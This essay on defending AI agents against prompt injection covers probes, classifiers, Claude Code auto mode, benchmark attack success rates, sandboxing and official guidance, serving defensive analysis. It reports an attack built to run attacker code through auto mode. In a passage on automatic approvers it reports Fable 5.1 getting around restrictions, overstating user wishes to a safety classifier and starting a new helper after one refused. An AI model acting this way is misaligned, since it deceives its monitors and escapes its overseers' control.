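Claude Code's auto mode pairs the probes with a classifier that checks tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently because they act at different points. This separation does help, particularly since the classifier never reads the tool results. But both layers depend on learned judgement, and an action that looks like a sensible part of the task may get past both. A program that compares a recipient with a fixed list is less likely to fail on the same attacks as a detector.

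One layer can weaken another. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to detect dangerous cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the Shade test above, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests went to the older model, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The two models' results aren't directly comparable, because the classifiers may have left Fable 5.1 with the easier requests. Still, a safeguard against one kind of misuse sent most requests to a model that failed to resist some attacks. Anthropic reports that it is working on how the classifiers interact.

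### How far trained resistance has come

In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the attacker's success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 99%. Evidently, nearly all attempts failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded quickly in others.

Results also varied with the kind of work. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card for the next model, Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

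Later models do much better on attacks collected in advance. Gray Swan built a benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on more than one model. Anthropic gives these results, without its probes:

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifteen attempts |
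|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at fifteen attempts, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because contestants had tailored attacks to them. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the percentages measure how well a model resists attacks that were written for other models and not adapted to it.

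In the coding scenarios, an earlier version of the Shade attacker succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Opus 5. After Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, its success rate against the same model on the same 40 scenarios rose to 90.9%. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it practises on the test scenarios themselves and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks discovery with every attempt. This objection is fair for an attack on a single company's private system, but weaker for a widely sold product, which an attacker can buy and practise on.

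The most direct comparison for the newest models is *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor. It takes long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks modelled on ones the company has seen in real products. Ordinary code checks whether each attack worked. PromptArmor labels the results "k=5", which apparently means five attempts per case.

| Model | Attack succeeds | Margin of error |
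|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ± 2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ± 2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ± 3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ± 4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ± 4.2 points |

Against Claude Opus 5, 4.8% of attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark and 10.0% within five attempts (k=5) on PromptArmor's, so the choice of attacks matters at least as much as the number of attempts. In PromptArmor's table, the margins of error overlap for neighbouring models, and the ranking differs from Gray Swan's, where the Claude models came first. PromptArmor also sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in showing that models remain vulnerable. Its figures are still useful for showing how widely models differ, with 51.4% of attacks succeeding against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 91.4% against Grok 4.5.

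*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If these scores are shares of attacks resisted, about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about 287 in 10,000 indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the earlier GPT-5.6, which failed rarely in direct chat and more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. A model's robustness score in chat is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves as an agent.

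### Do better models make strict monitors unnecessary?

The case for relaxing monitors is that a strict one can block half of an agent's legitimate work on open-ended tasks, as AgentDyn found, while stopping very few attacks if the model already obeys only one injection in a thousand. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny of Anthropic has argued that training, probes and an intent classifier together could reduce the success rate of unseen attacks to approximately zero.

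Whether a monitor is worth having then depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a month, ten of them contain an attack, and the model obeys 1% of attacks. On average, one attack succeeds every ten months. A perfect monitor would prevent it but also block 500 legitimate tasks a month, at a cost of £2 each. These figures are invented, but they show how the balance shifts:

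| Loss from one successful attack | Expected monthly loss without a monitor | Monthly cost of blocked work |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £100 | £1,000 |
| £100,000 | £10,000 | £1,000 |

The monitor is worth paying for only on the second agent. This result also depends on the 1% attack success rate, the least stable number in the calculation. If somebody finds an attack that works half the time, the first agent's expected loss rises from £100 to £5,000 a month, and its owner may not find out until afterwards. The increase on Opus 5, from 2.7% to 90.9%, was larger than this rise from 1% to 50%.

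There are other reasons to keep some enforcement even with a very resistant model. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes with little extra effort, so an attack that rarely works can still succeed on some of them. The model that answers may not be the one the customer chose, as happened with the fallbacks to Opus 4.8, and many companies run cheaper models that are far less resistant. Trained resistance may also weaken on unfamiliar tasks, as it did for Meta SecAlign on AgentDyn.

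A company can let a model trained to resist prompt injection read and draft freely, while keeping fixed rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Those rules rarely interfere with useful work because most tasks never trigger them.

### What a person can add

Some decisions depend on facts that are in neither the user's request nor the policy, but that the user may know. If the agent is about to pay an electricity bill it read in a file, the user may remember that the company has always used a different account. If the agent takes the project lead's name from a planning document, the user probably knows who leads the project.

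Users can apply what they know only if the approval request shows the relevant fact. "Pay £480 to an account you have never paid before?" gives an attentive user a reason to stop, whereas "Allow the agent to use the payment tool?" omits both the amount and the fact that the account is new. A monitor that records where each value came from can generate the more specific request.

People also stop reading questions that they nearly always answer in the same way. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company treats this as a sign of approval fatigue. It may well be one, but a reviewer who read every prompt carefully would also approve most of them, because nearly all the actions that a coding agent proposes are harmless. Measuring fatigue would require planting harmful requests among the ordinary ones and counting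 how many users refused them. Aljumaily and colleagues could only assume a rate of decline for their simulated reviewer.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, so the agent can work within them without asking. The remaining prompts concern actions outside those limits, which are more likely to deserve attention.

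### When a model replaces the approver

Auto mode goes further and lets a classifier answer most approval prompts. wunderwuzzi reports that auto mode has been the default in Claude Code since mid-August 2026.

Using a model to approve actions avoids the fatigue that makes people less careful after many requests. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. No attacker was involved in those cases, so the 17% isn't a miss rate for prompt injection. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%. The classifier is probably better than a user who clicks "approve" without looking, but worse than one who reads each command.

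Against injections collected in advance, auto mode does very well. Anthropic tested it in 110 browser environments, with ten attempts in each and attacks that had first been developed against the older Opus 4.7:

| Model | Attack succeeds, no safeguards | Attack succeeds, auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |

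An outside company that Anthropic hired ran 72 other scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. The independent security researcher wunderwuzzi then built an attack specifically for this target. When the user asked only for a summary of a website, the attack ran the attacker's code on the user's computer in 60% to 80% of attempts.

The two results are compatible. With no successes in 720 runs, the true success rate for attacks like the ones tested is probably below about 0.4%, but this is weak evidence about attacks designed to get past both layers. wunderwuzzi's sample was small, so the percentage is uncertain, but even a much lower rate would have shown that such an attack can work. wunderwuzzi concludes that auto mode is no substitute for running the agent in an isolated environment and watching what it does.

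An automatic approver also has to deal with agents that misstate what they are allowed to do. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions to reach a user's goal in less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, sometimes by overstating the user's wishes to a safety classifier. In one case, a helper agent refused a code-review task because the request came from another agent, not the user. Fable 5.1 reasoned that an instruction in a helper's opening prompt might pass for the user's own, so it started a new helper.

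No attacker took part, but an injection could exploit the same weakness. Anthropic found that the model underlying both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did. A monitor should therefore take the user's words directly from the harness and never from an agent's account of them. OpenAI seems to have a similar concern, since its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether the model respects "auto-review", an automatic check on its actions.

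### What the large developers deploy

The Hacker News (2025) quotes Google DeepMind as saying that robustness to indirect injection will require defences at every layer of a system. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all take roughly this approach, though they divide the work between the layers differently.

Detection is usually the first layer outside the model. Anthropic runs its probes across many of its products, and they are always on in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Google says its strategy for Gemini includes adversarial training and red-teaming, in which its own staff attack the system. The list of product defences it published in 2025 begins with classifiers that look for injections in emails and files. Microsoft has a similar classifier, Prompt Shields, and also marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions.

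To prevent data leaks, Google and Microsoft rely more on fixed rules. Gemini's interface doesn't load images from outside addresses, which blocks the route that EchoLeak used in Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft has described similar blocks on known ways of leaking data. These rules don't depend on recognising an attack, but they block only routes that somebody has thought of.

Coding and browser agents have the strictest enforcement. By default, OpenAI's Codex confines the agent's changes to the user's project folder and blocks network access for the commands it runs. Planted text can still make the agent write bad code, but a command that tries to upload the code will fail. Google announced in December 2025 that it would limit which websites the agent in its Chrome browser could read from and act on during a task. A second model checks each proposed action against the user's goal, and it receives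 only a description of the action, not the web page. Google and Anthropic separately took the same precaution of keeping untrusted text away from the model that checks the action.

All four companies keep a person involved for some actions. For example, OpenAI's browsing agent asks before it completes a purchase, and Gemini asks before it deletes a calendar event. The companies differ most over routine work. Anthropic now lets a classifier approve most of a coding agent's actions, and justifies this with measured success rates. Codex's sandbox gives a narrower guarantee that doesn't depend on any measurement, but it also blocks legitimate work that needs the network or holds it for approval.

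CaMeL and FIDES, which track the source of every value, came out of research at Google and Microsoft. But none of the four companies has said that it runs such a system throughout its main assistant. Two probable reasons are the loss of utility in the published tests and the need to rebuild existing agents.

### Official guidance

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts the least faith in detection. In its post comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to use ordinary, non-AI safeguards to limit what the system can then do. The NCSC accepts that marking untrusted text and training the model make attacks harder, but advises buyers to be suspicious of any supplier who claims to have stopped prompt injection. It also recommends logging failed tool calls, which may be the first sign of an attack, and warns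 that a language model may be unsuitable for an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

NIST takes a similar position in its 2025 catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Because no current mitigation protects fully, it suggests designing systems to assume that injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material. For example, it suggests using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted data only through a well-defined interface. CaMeL and FIDES are both designed this way.

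OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications. Its recommendations cover every layer, including filtering inputs and outputs, giving the application the least privilege it needs, separating outside content from the rest of the prompt, and requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions. OWASP doesn't rank these measures, so a company could install a filter and an approval button and believe it had followed the advice, even though the limits on privilege would be the essential part under the British guidance.

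This guidance and current products conflict most clearly over approval. OWASP asks for a human decision on high-risk actions, while auto mode lets a classifier decide which actions are risky and whether to block them. A company that follows OWASP while using auto mode has to write its own list of actions that always require human approval, and enforce that list outside the model.
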